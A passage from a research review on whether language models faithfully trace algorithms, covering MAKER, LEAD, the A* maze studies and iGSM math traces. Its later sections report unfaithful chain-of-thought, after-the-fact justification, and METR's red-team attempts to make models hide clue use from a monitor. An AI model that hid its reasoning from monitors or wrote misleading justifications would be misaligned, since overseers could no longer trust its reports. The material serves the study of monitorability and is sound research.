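Panda and colleagues also counted the steps in each response and found that long procedures more often had too few. For Qwen3-4B, the share of responses with exactly the right number fell by 54 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. They did the counting with a program that looks for the word "Step" followed by a number, which causes several problems:

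- A correct response can have the wrong count. In one printed example, Olmo-3-7B numbers the two starting values as steps 1 and 2, so its perfect trace of a five-step procedure has seven steps.
- A response with a plain numbered list, such as the one from Mistral-7B, contains no matches even if it includes every step.
- The count doesn't show whether the steps are right. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by more than 55 points, while its share of exact counts changed by less than 3.

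The prompt may also have caused some of the missing steps. Its instructions are to show every intermediate value but also to output only the final answer. gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model, often gave only the answer. Missing steps probably do increase with length, since the prompt was the same for short and long procedures, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The MD5 experiment shows skipped steps more clearly because Pai and Xian could compare every tool call with the correct one. MD5 has 64 rounds, numbered from 0, and in seven of the long runs the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. None of the successful runs contained this jump. The most common new error in the values was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. Nearly half of the 71 runs without a final code ended within the first 24 calls, which doesn't fit a constant risk of failure at each step.

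The model's success rate also fell sharply when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning from the prompt. Moving that text from the reasoning channel into the model's ordinary messages didn't help, and the model then usually failed within the first 24 calls. By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models did well on the running-sum test even though the system deleted their earlier thinking. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which difference matters, but they show that deleting old text can either help or harm a long run.

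## Giving the model one step at a time

To trace an algorithm, a model has to choose each step, work out the new state, and find that state again as the text grows. A long run mixes these jobs, so a wrong answer after 200 steps doesn't show which one failed. Some researchers therefore split a run into single steps and hand part of the work to an ordinary program.

### Breadth-first search in stages

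*Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAGMA, an early benchmark of this kind. It uses five graph algorithms from CLRS and scores every stage of a run. At each stage, the model receives the graph and the correct answers to all earlier stages, and must give the next answer.

Breadth-first search, for example, keeps a queue of points to explore. It takes the first point from the queue, adds any newly found neighbours to the end, and repeats until the queue is empty. In an illustration from the paper, the search starts at point 3, which is linked to points 0 and 1. Point 0 is also linked to point 2.

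| Point taken from the queue | New neighbours | Queue afterwards | Points found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | none | 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | none | empty | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

In the basic version, the model writes only the points found so far. Once this list stops changing, the model can get the later stages right by copying its previous answer. The list stops changing quickly in MAGMA because its graphs contain about half of all possible links. With 15 points, a given point has about a 1% chance of being more than two links from the start.

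Taylor and colleagues trained several models with seven or eight billion parameters on these stages. One of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, got 93% of the intermediate stages of breadth-first search right on graphs with 5 points and 74% on graphs with 10. On Floyd–Warshall it scored 65% and 53%. The results for larger graphs are less trustworthy, since the paper's table gives this model the same breadth-first search score, 38.57%, at 15, 20 and 50 points, which looks like a copying error.

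In another version, the prompts also contained the queue and the unvisited neighbours of the current point. The trained models did worse with this information, even though it should have made each stage easier, so keeping track of some information for a model doesn't always help.

MAGMA's "trajectory accuracy" is the average accuracy over all stages, not the share of runs with no mistakes. Since every prompt contains correct earlier answers, the benchmark can't measure how a model performs after making a mistake.

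### A program that keeps the state

Podstawski trained separate versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, for each of six algorithms. The model names one action, such as a link to add, and a program applies it and writes the new state into the next prompt. Podstawski tested the models both with correct states and with the states their own actions had produced. The test set had 150 new graphs of 20 to 30 points.

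Before this training, the models got no final answers right in 1,800 runs, and asking for a short chain of thought didn't help. The prompt gave the format of an action but no example, so the models may also have lacked some conventions, such as which of two equal links to take first.

One of the measures is *prefix survival*, the share of runs whose first k actions are all correct. Suppose that of three four-step runs, one is perfect, one goes wrong at step 3, and one at step 1. Survival is then 2/3 after the first and second steps and 1/3 after the third and fourth, so the mean is 1/2. Podstawski also counted corrections in a test where a program replaces every wrong action with the right one, so the run always continues from a correct state.

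The table gives Llama's result first and Qwen's second. Prim's algorithm, like Borůvka's, connects all the points with the lowest total weight, but it grows a single tree. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point.

| Algorithm | Right actions from correct states | Right final answers | Mean prefix survival | Average step of first error | Corrections per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
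| Breadth-first search | 99.9% / 97.0% | 97.3% / 95.3% | 97.8% / 94.3% | 10.3 / 6.6 | 0.03 / 0.77 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% / 97.0% | 96.0% / 94.0% | 97.0% / 93.9% | 17.0 / 6.9 | 0.04 / 0.77 |
| Colouring (neighbours must differ) | 98.8% / 99.2% | 80.0% / 86.0% | 92.3% / 93.9% | 23.6 / 21.7 | 0.31 / 0.19 |
| Borůvka | 92.7% / 92.9% | 21.3% / 25.3% | 73.1% / 70.4% | 20.7 / 20.0 | 1.79 / 1.73 |
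| Prim | 93.9% / 87.7% | 41.3% / 14.7% | 61.4% / 42.4% | 15.3 / 12.3 | 1.49 / 3.00 |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% / 86.7% | 13.3% / 17.3% | 15.5% / 18.3% | 4.5 / 4.3 | 4.19 / 3.39 |

All the runs have about 25 steps, so length can't explain the differences. The three algorithms with low scores require the model to compare weights or distances. Dijkstra's also requires more in each action, because the model has to give the new distances as well as the next point. These small models had serious difficulty choosing the right action even when a program kept the state.

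The number of corrections is the error rate from correct states multiplied by the number of steps, so it adds less information than it seems to. For Llama on Dijkstra's algorithm, 16.46% of 25.47 steps is 4.19 corrections.

On breadth-first search, Qwen made about 115 wrong choices across the 150 graphs but failed on only 7 graphs. If nearly all the errors were on those 7, each had about 16. On Borůvka's algorithm, the errors were spread over many more graphs, and most runs began well but failed near the end.

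The gap between the first two columns doesn't show that a model gets worse after its own mistakes. If errors were independent, Llama's 92.7% on Borůvka's algorithm would give about 16% perfect runs, slightly below its actual score of 21.3%.

Some answers marked as failures may be correct. The weights are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so many links have the same weight and a graph can have several trees with the lowest total weight. The scoring accepts only the one chosen by the reference program. Llama produced a tree connecting all the points in about 55% of its runs on Borůvka's algorithm, but the study doesn't report how many of these trees had the lowest total weight.

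### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a team from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used a system called MAKER to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER prompts a model for one move per request. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that the model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is fairly small and isn't a reasoning model.

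Each prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a two-part strategy:

- If the previous move didn't involve disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 to the next peg in the order 0, 1, 2, 0.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

With two disks, this strategy moves disk 1 to peg 1, disk 2 to peg 2, and then disk 1 to peg 2. It works for any even number of disks and needs no recursion. The model replies with its move and the new position, and a program copies only those two things into the next prompt. Unlike Podstawski's models, GPT-4.1-mini has to update the position itself.

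The model made errors on 0.22% of a sample of steps. The models' error rates hardly changed as the number of disks increased, whereas in Apple's experiment larger towers seemed to make even the early moves less reliable. This suggests that a taller tower doesn't make a single move much harder. The strategy is also much easier to follow than Apple's recursive one, so the short prompts may not fully explain the low error rates.

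### Voting on each move

An error rate of 0.22% would still produce about 2,300 wrong moves in a run of this length. MAKER therefore samples each move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, because it has k more right votes than wrong ones. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so

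chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With p = 0.9978, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer counts) | 1 in 455 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | about 1 in 93 million | 98.9% |

The team chose a lead of three. Most moves then need only three votes, so the whole run takes a little over three million requests. Increasing the lead by one vote reduces the error rate by a factor of about 450, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

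Voting becomes expensive if the model is often wrong. The team estimated what it would cost to have a 95% chance of a perfect run with each of several models:

| Model | Errors per step | Lead required | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

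gpt-oss-20B is the cheapest choice even though it makes 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1-mini, because its low price offsets the cost of the extra votes it needs. The team used GPT-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable.

They also argue for asking for only one move at a time. If each request covers m moves, two answers match only if all m moves match, and the cost rises by a factor of about 1 / p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. This factor grows exponentially with m, but slowly when p is close to 1. At GPT-4.1-mini's error rate, asking for ten moves at a time would cost only about 2% more than asking for one, by this formula. The better argument for single moves is that p may fall when a model writes several moves in a row, which the formula ignores.

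### Rejected replies and a difficult move

The formula assumes that errors on the same move are independent. To test this, the team ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps. It made roughly 22 errors in each run, but never on the same step in both. Most errors were therefore not tied to particular positions, although a sample of 10,000 could easily miss a few bad positions among a million.

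Before the vote, MAKER also rejects any reply that has the wrong format or is longer than 750 tokens. Replies above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2 and concluded that disk 2 could move. It then found three seemingly legal moves, when there should have been only one under the strategy, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

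Long replies were rare, so rejecting them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes on a move were both wrong less often.

One move still took 18 votes to decide. Disk 1 was on peg 0, disk 13 was alone on peg 1, and peg 2 held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was disk 2 to peg 1. Some replies read the list for peg 2 from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two sample replies made this wrong move but wrote disk 13 at opposite ends of the list. MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

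### When the votes agree on a mistake

If a model is wrong more than half the time on some move and keeps making the same mistake, voting makes things worse. With p = 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of being first to lead by three votes and a 2% chance of being first to lead by ten. When the wrong answer wins, the next request starts from the wrong position, and nothing in the prompt reveals the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

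Checker Jumping has a few such moves for both o4-mini and GPT-5.2. The researchers' method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context at these points. It first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they disagree, it asks for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

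This works because a move can be easier when the model reaches it from an earlier position. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in 50% of attempts when the request started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two or three moves earlier.

The results for o4-mini with each method were:

| Method | 11 per side | 12 per side | 13 per side |
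|---|---|---|---|
| One move per request | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a lead of three votes | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

LEAD did better on the largest puzzle than on the middle one. Each score comes from 50 runs, so the difference could be partly chance, but it also fits the idea that a few difficult moves matter more than length.

LEAD uses many more tokens than ordinary voting. With 13 checkers per side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution (some 36,000 per move), compared with 1.5 million. LEAD can also miss an error if all its first votes agree on it. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers per side that Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of first votes to 70.

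Pushkin and Abbé's results are good evidence that voting alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence against MAKER, because their comparison left out MAKER's rejection of malformed replies. In the Tower of Hanoi run, MAKER rejected any position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. In Checker Jumping, counting the checkers would catch the most common mistake, a dropped or added checker, and the system could then ask the model again. Pushkin and Abbé say it is unclear how much rejecting replies this way would help with systematic errors, and they didn't test it.

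They tested choosing a move and updating the board separately, with 32 votes for each step. When o4-mini only had to update the board after a given move, it did about as badly as when it had to do the whole step. This confirms that updating the board was the main obstacle, and a program like Podstawski's would have removed that obstacle. Numbering the checkers might also help, since the disks in Tower of Hanoi have numbers and o4-mini rarely miscopied them.

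### Who is doing the tracing?

The experiments give the model different shares of the work:

| Experiment | Chooses the step | Updates the state | Supplies the state for the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | model | model | benchmark, always correct |
| Podstawski | model | program | program |
| MAKER | model | model, by vote | program |
| LEAD | model | model, by vote | program |

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) credits MAKER's success to how the system divides the work, and presents it as something no single model can do. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly attributes the result to small subtasks and repeated votes, which together reach a depth at which it says a single model would fail. The comparison with a single model is somewhat unfair, because listing a million moves would take about ten million tokens, far more than the models in these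 experiments could write in one response.

The program in MAKER carries the position from one request to the next, repeats the requests, counts the votes, and stops after a fixed number of moves, but it has no rule for choosing a move. The only part specific to the puzzle is the check on the list of disks, which would accept an illegal position such as disk 13 on top of disk 2. The model applies the strategy and writes every new position. A model that couldn't do this would fail however many votes it had. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, got every sampled step wrong.

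The complete system therefore produced a faithful trace, and the model could carry out one step of the algorithm from almost any position in the run. This tests step accuracy and gives little evidence of whether GPT-4.1-mini could keep track of its position in a long trace of its own. The result does make it less likely that the earlier Tower of Hanoi failures occurred because language models can't apply the puzzle's rules to a large tower.

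A few lines of code could produce the same moves without the model. The approach would be more useful for tasks whose steps no simple program can carry out, but for those tasks it would be harder to define the steps and to recognize when two answers agree. The Cognizant team began to address the difficulty of defining steps with a version in which GPT-4.1-mini proposes ways to split a task and votes on them. With enough votes, it solved all the tested multiplications of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. A program still ran the procedure and limited how many times the model could split a problem.

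## Right answers with invalid traces

When MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi, the written moves were the answer, but in most trace tests the steps lead up to a separate answer. Zheng and colleagues took a right answer as a sign that the steps were right. Other researchers have tested that inference by training models on traces that a program can check line by line. Some of these models write steps that don't lead to the right answer, then give the right answer anyway, so it isn't obvious what the steps contribute.

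### Mazes and A* search

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest route. In a maze, it keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored and a closed list of cells it has explored. Each cell n gets a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number of steps left. The estimate is the distance to the goal if there were no walls, |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|. A* repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds its free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it reads the route back to the start.

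For example, take a corridor of four cells, (0,0) to (3,0), with the start at (1,0) and the goal at (3,0). In the trace, the two numbers marked "c" are g and h:

| Trace | What happens | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| create 1 0 c0 c2 | the start goes on the open list | 2 |
| close 1 0 c0 c2 | A* explores the start | |
| create 0 0 c1 c3 | it finds the left neighbour | 4 |
| create 2 0 c1 c1 | it finds the right neighbour | 2 |
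| close 2 0 c1 c1 | it explores the cell with the lower score | |
| create 3 0 c2 c0 | it finds the goal | 2 |
| close 3 0 c2 c0 | the search ends | |

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on such traces. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze of 30 by 30 cells, its A* trace and the resulting path. One model was trained on loop-free mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, and another on grids with randomly placed walls.

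Their checker replays a trace with its own open and closed lists. It marks the trace invalid if a line is malformed, refers to a wall, or adds a cell that isn't next to the last closed one. A trace also fails if it closes a cell twice, closes one that isn't on the open list, never reaches the goal, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. The checker doesn't test the order of exploration, so in the corridor a model could close the left neighbour first and still pass, although A* would never do that. Passing the check is therefore necessary for a trace to be faithful to A*, but not sufficient.

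The researchers tested each model on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds. The table shows the share of correct paths, with the share of those paths that had a valid trace in brackets:

| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson mazes, paths only | Wilson mazes, correct traces | Wilson mazes, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% (97.7%) | 83.3% (0%) | 40.8% (89.0%) | 45.8% (0%) |
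| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9% | 83.2% (97.2%) | 85.0% (0%) | 44.6% (93.0%) | 51.0% (0%) |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0% | 54.0% (92.0%) | 52.6% (0%) | 19.9% (85.4%) | 29.0% (0%) |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% (0%) | 62.1% (85.2%) | 95.4% (0%) |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% (0%) | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% (0%) |

After training on correct traces, the random-wall model still wrote an invalid trace before 19% of its correct paths on random-wall mazes. The figure for the Wilson model on Wilson mazes was only about 2%, so Zheng and colleagues' inference would have worked well there.

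Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on Wilson mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and it did less well on mazes that needed longer searches. On new mazes in the training range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces. When the true trace had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model found only 16.2% of the paths, and only 51.8% of those had valid traces.

### Traces from other mazes

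For the "swapped" models in the table, the researchers shuffled the traces among the training mazes. A training example might show one maze, a search through a different maze, and then the correct path for the first maze. The models learned to write similarly irrelevant searches before their answers, and the checker rejected every trace.

These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. The Wilson model with swapped traces solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, compared with 10.0% for a model trained only on paths. The pattern held for the random-wall models when the researchers retrained them from different random weights and with a different shuffle. There was no paths-only model for random walls, so those results don't show how much the swapped traces helped.

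Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than correct content. With a smaller training set, accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces but recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A model may also benefit from the extra computation of writing more tokens, whatever their content. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarizes an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens worked almost as well as a chain of thought on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel. The maze experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

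A repeat with Qwen3-8B, a general language model, gives a different picture. Valmeekam and colleagues trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes, this time with each A* step written as an English sentence:

| Further training | Wilson | Depth-first | Caves with loops | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
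| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers consider these results largely consistent with the first experiment because training on swapped traces still brought a large gain over the untrained model. But training on paths alone brought the same gain or more on three of the four kinds of maze, so the swapped traces seem to have added nothing there. Correct traces helped a lot on depth-first mazes. After training on correct traces, Qwen produced valid traces for all of its correct paths on mazes without loops, but for only 33.7% of those in caves and 6.6% of those on random-wall grids. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before, in which case it mainly had to learn the answer format.

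### Reinforcement learning rewards the path

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding right answers without checking the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their small models this way on 10,000 new mazes.

The Wilson model improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on its own kind of maze, and nearly all its correct paths still had valid traces. The random-wall model improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the two figures shows that it gave both a correct path and a valid trace on about 46% of mazes before this training and 39% afterwards, so all of its improvement came from correct paths with invalid traces. The model trained on swapped traces also improved, from 89.1% to 98.5%, and still wrote no valid traces.

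This is good evidence that rewarding answers can make traces less reliable, at least in small models, though this didn't happen with the Wilson model.

The length of a trace can also be a misleading sign of how hard a problem is. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model usually wrote longer traces when A* needed a longer search, but on random-wall grids the two lengths were unrelated. The researchers also gave the model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, where A* needs very little search. The model solved five of them and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

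### School mathematics with a checker

Irrelevant traces turned out to be much less useful in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), which uses word problems from a generator called iGSM. The generator records which quantities each step needs. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs each marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts:

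| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- It defines every quantity before using it.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem requires.
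- The arithmetic is right.
- The last step defines the quantity in the question.

Suppose a model adds the ilea to the manatees per marsh instead of the salivary glands. The two quantities happen to be equal, so it still gets 21 + 18, but the trace is invalid because the step uses the wrong quantity. A trace that can't be parsed is also invalid.

The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems of each length:

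| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The increase is well supported. A second model and one with twice as much training had almost the same share of invalid traces at 23 operations, about 32% and 29%. But the reasons for the 750 invalid traces at that length show that 31.6% is a poor estimate of how often a model reasons wrongly and still gets the right answer:

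| Why the trace is invalid | Traces |
|---|---|
| It can't be parsed | 352 |
| A step uses the wrong quantity but gets the same value or result | 234 |
| A wrong value is later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value affects the answer, which is right by chance | 20 |
| Other reasons | 25 |

Nearly half of these cases are formatting failures. Only about 6% of the right answers at this length came after a step known to have a wrong value. A wrong step can also still lead to the right answer because there are only 23 possible values and around 15% of the answers are zero. With ordinary arithmetic, a wrong step would probably make the answer wrong more often.

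About half of the 750 traces have readable steps and correct arithmetic, and fail only when the checker compares them with the problem. A reader who only checks that each line follows from the ones before would miss these errors.

### When the content of a trace matters

The researchers also trained models on swapped and partly shuffled traces. In the shuffled versions, they replaced the first sentences of each trace with a jumble of the same tokens and left the rest intact. None of these models wrote a valid trace in the tests:

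| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Training on swapped traces worked slightly worse than training without traces. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but on the longest problems it did little better than always answering zero. The researchers suggest that longer problems need more consecutive steps, whereas a new kind of maze only changes the layout of a grid of the same size. This is consistent with the limit on how much a transformer can compute before it writes anything.

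The shuffled traces show that an invalid trace can still help. The jumbled opening contains the right names and values for the problem, and readable steps follow it. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, three times as many as the model without traces.

Even a valid trace can give the wrong impression of how a model works. Ye and colleagues had earlier taken the short solutions of iGSM models as evidence of planning, because the models computed only the quantities they needed. In the training problems, though, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain. When the question was changed to ask for an earlier quantity, the model sometimes continued towards the last one. On 20-operation problems, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. This share is still small, but nearly all the extra quantities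 led towards the original question, which suggests that the model had partly learned to compute towards the end of the chain.

### A graph network that sorts early

A similar mismatch appears in a network that isn't a language model. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a standard graph network from the CLRS benchmark to sort lists of 16 numbers and to predict the intermediate states of insertion sort along the way. The network became much better at predicting the final order but hardly improved on the intermediate states.

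After each round, they then took the network's internal numbers and applied the part of the network that reads out the final answer. This gave a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs by round 4 and for 52 by round 10. A real insertion sort didn't finish any of these lists before step 14, so the network had enough information to sort many of them long before insertion sort would have.

This is strong evidence that the network wasn't following insertion sort, but it doesn't show what method the network used. The readout normally runs only at the end, so a sorted list in round 4 doesn't mean the network had finished. Early sorting is also unsurprising in this design, because every number can exchange messages with all the others in each round.

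Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that can swap only neighbouring numbers and must return to a small set of fixed states after each step. After training on lists of 16, it sorted lists of 64 and 128 perfectly. But without explicit training on when to stop moving one number and start on the next, it failed even on lists of 16. The network followed insertion sort only after the researchers had built much of the algorithm into it.

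### The case against calling traces reasoning

Drawing on the maze experiments and related work, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people shouldn't interpret the tokens a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thinking. A person who writes "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but the same word in a model's output doesn't show that anything similar happened inside the model, because training on human text would lead it to produce such phrases anyway.

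Ordinary language models trained to answer questions also did better when trained on incorrect steps with correct final answers than when trained on correct steps. In a study with human readers, DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most useful for training other models, but the readers rated them lowest for clarity.

They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance. They also accept that some traces may make sense to a reader, but they consider this accidental and think users shouldn't rely on it. Their argument excludes tool calls, whose meaning depends on the outside program that runs them.

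The evidence comes largely from one research group. Subbarao Kambhampati co-authored the position paper, the maze study and the school mathematics study.

One reply is that models trained on only one kind of trace may differ from general models. When a model is trained only on mazes paired with irrelevant searches, nothing in its training connects the search with the path, whereas a general model has learned from a great deal of text in which the steps do lead to the conclusion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* warns against applying its results directly to leading models. The Qwen3-8B results give this reply only limited support. After training on correct traces, Qwen wrote valid ones slightly more often than the small Wilson model on mazes without loops, but in caves and on random-wall grids most of its correct paths had invalid traces.

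The small models still show that a model can give a right answer and a trace in the right format even when the steps are invalid. Finding out whether this happens often in deployed models requires testing those models.

### After-the-fact justification in deployed models

Tests on deployed models mostly concern chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is about whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which the text can fail to do this and a test for each:

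| Possible problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Add something that influences the answer and check whether the text mentions it |
| Writing helps the model, but the words don't reflect the computation | Change or remove some of the text and see whether performance drops as expected |
| The wording contains a hidden code | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops |

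The swapped maze traces are an extreme case of the second problem. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to October 2026 and found that none of the three reported a full set of these tests.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the first problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. The correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these attempts, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places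 on different continents.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. Some of the results were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
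| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did much better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had only two unfaithful pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the yes-or-no bias in a model's internal activity before it began to write, which supports the idea that it wrote the reasons after settling on an answer. But they haven't ruled out the other explanation that reordering the question leads the model to recall different facts.

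A low rate of contradictory answers doesn't prove that the text is faithful either. A model can give the right answer and describe a method it didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when adding 36 and 59, and the test wouldn't detect this. The questions also need few steps, so a model may be able to decide on its answer before it writes, whereas it usually can't produce the result of a long algorithm without writing out the steps.

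### Tasks that are too hard without writing

The evaluation group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B each a mathematics problem that the model had failed ten times out of ten, together with a clue to the answer. If the model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

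Anthropic had used a similar test in which the clue stated the answer. METR added clues that take some work to interpret, such as a line of code that adds 4,002 to the length of a Latin phrase. To find out which clues required a chain of thought, the researchers asked the model to interpret each one immediately, without writing out its reasoning. If it succeeded no more than 1% of the time, they concluded that it needed a chain of thought to interpret that clue.

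Models used such clues in 21,272 runs and plausibly hid both the clue and the steps they took to interpret it in only three. METR says even these three may be mistakes in the test, because the model might have solved the original problem.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7, METR counts this false explanation as faithful because it contains the main steps. Under a stricter rule that the model must mention the clue, models were often unfaithful even with difficult clues.

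For many purposes, the lenient definition is more useful, because someone who sees the multiplication can tell that the model isn't solving the original problem. METR had another model, o3, read the text without seeing the clue and judge whether there had been one. o3 was right about 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. People with experience in misleading models spent 119 hours trying to write prompts that would make the models hide their use of clues, but they couldn't get the models to hide their use of the difficult ones.

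But the setting was artificial. METR told the models to use the clues because they often ignored them otherwise, and this instruction may have led the models to discuss the clues more openly. The runs with and without clues also used different problems and prompts, which could have made them easier to tell apart. METR used only prompts to try to make models hide their steps, and suggests that training might be more effective.

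METR's argument applies well to long traces. In the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, even very large models could add only about six numbers without writing out steps, so a correct answer to a longer sum almost certainly depended on the trace. But a necessary trace can still contain mistakes. The small model in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* clearly needed its traces on long problems, yet its right answers on those problems were the most likely to have invalid steps. METR's judge looked for the main steps and didn't check each one against an exact record.

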